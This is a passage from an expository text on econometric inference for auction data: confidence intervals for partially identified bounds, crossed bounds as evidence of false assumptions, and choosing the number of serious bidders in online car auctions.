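Suppose the estimated bounds on F(100) are 0.20 and 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.02. To cover the whole set, the analyst can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end and extend the range by 1.96 standard errors, to between 0.161 and 0.339. To cover only the true value, she can allow a 5 percent chance of error at each end and extend the range by 1.645 standard errors, to between 0.167 and 0.333. The smaller extension is enough because if F(100) is really 0.30, for example, only an error in the upper bound is likely to exclude it, since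 the lower bound is far away.

This reasoning fails when the bounds are close together, because an error at either end could then exclude the true value. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski solved this in 2004 with an interval that adjusts to the distance between the bounds:

F̂<sub>L</sub> − cs<sub>L</sub> to F̂<sub>U</sub> + cs<sub>U</sub>,

where F̂<sub>L</sub> and F̂<sub>U</sub> are the estimated bounds and s<sub>L</sub> and s<sub>U</sub> are their standard errors. For 95 percent confidence, the multiple c solves

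Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95.

Here w is the estimated distance between the bounds (or zero if they cross), s is the larger standard error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below z. The multiple c is 1.645 when the bounds are five standard errors apart, 1.77 when they are half a standard error apart, and 1.96 when they coincide. Molinari explains that Jörg Stoye later identified a weakness in this method when the true distance is close to zero. Stoye suggested first testing whether the bounds are close and using the larger multiple if they are. This matters for English auctions because the bounds nearly coincide whenever bidding resembles the button auction model.

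Which confidence interval to report depends on its use. Most recent work uses intervals designed to cover the true value, but Molinari cites an argument that policymakers who want robust decisions may prefer to cover the whole identified set. A seller who wants a guaranteed minimum revenue also needs the intervals to cover F at every price at once, because revenue depends on the whole of F. Intervals that each cover F at a single price 95 percent of the time can miss it at one or more prices far more than 5 percent of the time.

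Confidence intervals don't solve the problem of missing low bids, because resampling auctions that contain no low bids can't produce any. In the simulations with ten bidders, 95 percent intervals from the second-highest bid alone covered the true F at only 78 percent of points. Coverage was 99 percent when Kim and colleagues chose which bid ranks to use at each price.

### Chance or a false assumption?

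Suppose the estimated lower bound on F(100) is 0.32 and the upper bound is 0.26. The analyst can calculate how much she would have to relax the bounds to make them meet, which here is 0.03 each. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) uses this idea for a broad class of models. If the assumptions are true, this adjustment quickly disappears as the sample grows, so if it persists, at least one assumption is false. An adjustment of 0.03 would be unremarkable if each bound had a standard error of 0.04, but hard to attribute to chance if the standard errors were 0.005.

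In the timber sales, the bounds crossed when Haile and Tamer compared less similar tracts. Doing so also put more data behind each estimate, which should have reduced sampling error. The bounds more likely crossed because differences between the tracts made valuations correlated.

A confidence interval can look normal even when the estimated bounds cross. If both standard errors are 0.02, the Imbens–Manski interval for the crossed bounds runs from 0.281 to 0.299. It looks about nine times as precise as the earlier interval from 0.167 to 0.333, although no value of F(100) fits the estimates. Andrews and Kwon, in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, call this spurious precision. With more data, the standard errors would shrink until the interval was empty, making the conflict obvious.

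### Narrow bounds can be wrong

False assumptions can also narrow the bounds so much that they exclude the truth, without making them cross. In the earlier example of timber tracts, average valuations were between $40 and $50 for small tracts and between $60 and $80 for large ones, a difference of $10 to $40. Suppose the average for medium tracts, whose volume is exactly halfway between the two, is between $64 and $74. If the analyst assumes that valuations rise in a straight line with volume, the range for the difference between large and small tracts shrinks to between $28 and $32. But the true averages might be $45 for small tracts, $69 for medium and $70 for large, in which case the true difference is $25, which is outside that range.

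If the range for medium tracts started at $66 instead of $64, no straight line would fit and the analyst would discover the mistake. At $64, a line still fits, and the mistake makes the estimate look precise. Ponomareva and Tamer (2011) study this problem in *Misspecification in moment inequality models*. Molinari describes one remedy, which is to find the best straight-line approximation to every set of averages within the ranges. With equally many tracts of each size, this gives a difference of $10 to $40, and the result has a clear meaning even if the true relationship is curved.

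Using only part of the information creates a similar risk. Suppose one analyst studies two-bidder auctions and finds that F(100) is between 0.20 and 0.30, while another studies three-bidder auctions in the same market and finds that it is between 0.35 and 0.40. Neither sees a crossing, but if they assume the same F for both kinds of auction, at least one of their assumptions must be false. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that, in a general class of models, when no value fits all the inequalities, different selections of them can give very narrow answers that do not overlap. Haile and Tamer's bounds can have this problem because they leave out the inequalities that involve several bids from the same auction.

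Andrews and Kwon point out that formal tests often fail to detect false assumptions, so passing one is weak evidence that a model is right. They developed new diagnostics, along with confidence sets for a pseudo-true value, which is roughly the value that comes closest to satisfying the inequalities when none satisfies them all. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) defines a pseudo-true set that does not depend on which inequalities the analyst uses to describe the model, which avoids the disagreement between the two analysts. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) offers an interval that always contains at least one value.

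These methods are more stable when assumptions fail, but they do not recover the true valuations. A seller who sets a reserve price using the distribution that comes closest to fitting the observed bids has no guarantee about her revenue. An analyst who uses a method whose interval is never empty should therefore also report whether the original bounds crossed.

### Who counts as a bidder?

The Cars and Bids auctions show how hard it can be to find the cause of a crossing. Kim and colleagues had complete bidding histories, so they could calculate a second upper bound on F, the distribution of bidders' tastes. They divided each bid by the estimated quality of the car and took the highest result for each bidder. By Assumption 1, the bidder's taste is at least that high. The share of bidders whose highest adjusted bid is at or below some level is therefore an upper bound on F at that level.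 This bound doesn't depend on the number of bidders in each auction.

The lower bound does depend on the number of bidders. Suppose the upper limit on losing bidders' tastes is at or below some level in half of the auctions. The lower bound on F at that level is 0.88 with 14 bidders per auction, but only 0.80 with eight. When Kim and colleagues counted everyone who bid, typically 14 people per auction, the lower bound was above the new upper bound at 20 to 30 of the points they checked in each group of vehicles.

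They concluded that many of the 14 were casual bidders with lower valuations, and tried four ways of counting the serious ones:

| Who counts as a serious bidder | Typical number |
|---|---|
| Anyone who bid more than half of the winning price | 8 |
| Anyone who bid in the last two days (few auctions had usable times) | 5 |
| Number implied by the gaps between the higher bids | 6–7 |
| Anyone whose highest bid was in the top 90 percent of the price range | 10–11 |

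Lower bounds based on six or eight serious bidders nearly eliminated the crossing. The average width of the bounds rose from 12–18 percentage points to 15–29, so the original bounds were narrow partly because the bidder count was too high.

This explanation is plausible, but the crossing's disappearance is weak evidence for it. Reducing the count always lowers the lower bound, so it would also remove a crossing that had another cause. For example, if an enthusiast bid unusually high for one favorite model, her highest adjusted bid would overstate her taste for the other cars, and the new upper bound would be too low. Bidders who were waiting for better cars could also have made the lower bound too high.

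Identifying serious bidders by their bids is also risky. Assumptions 1 and 2 allow someone with a high valuation to bid low early on and stop because others have already passed her limit. Excluding her makes the count too low, which makes the lower bound on F too cautious but can make an upper bound calculated from the second-highest bid wrong. An analyst who is unsure of the count can use the smallest plausible number for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. The resulting range is wider but doesn't require deciding exactly who was serious.
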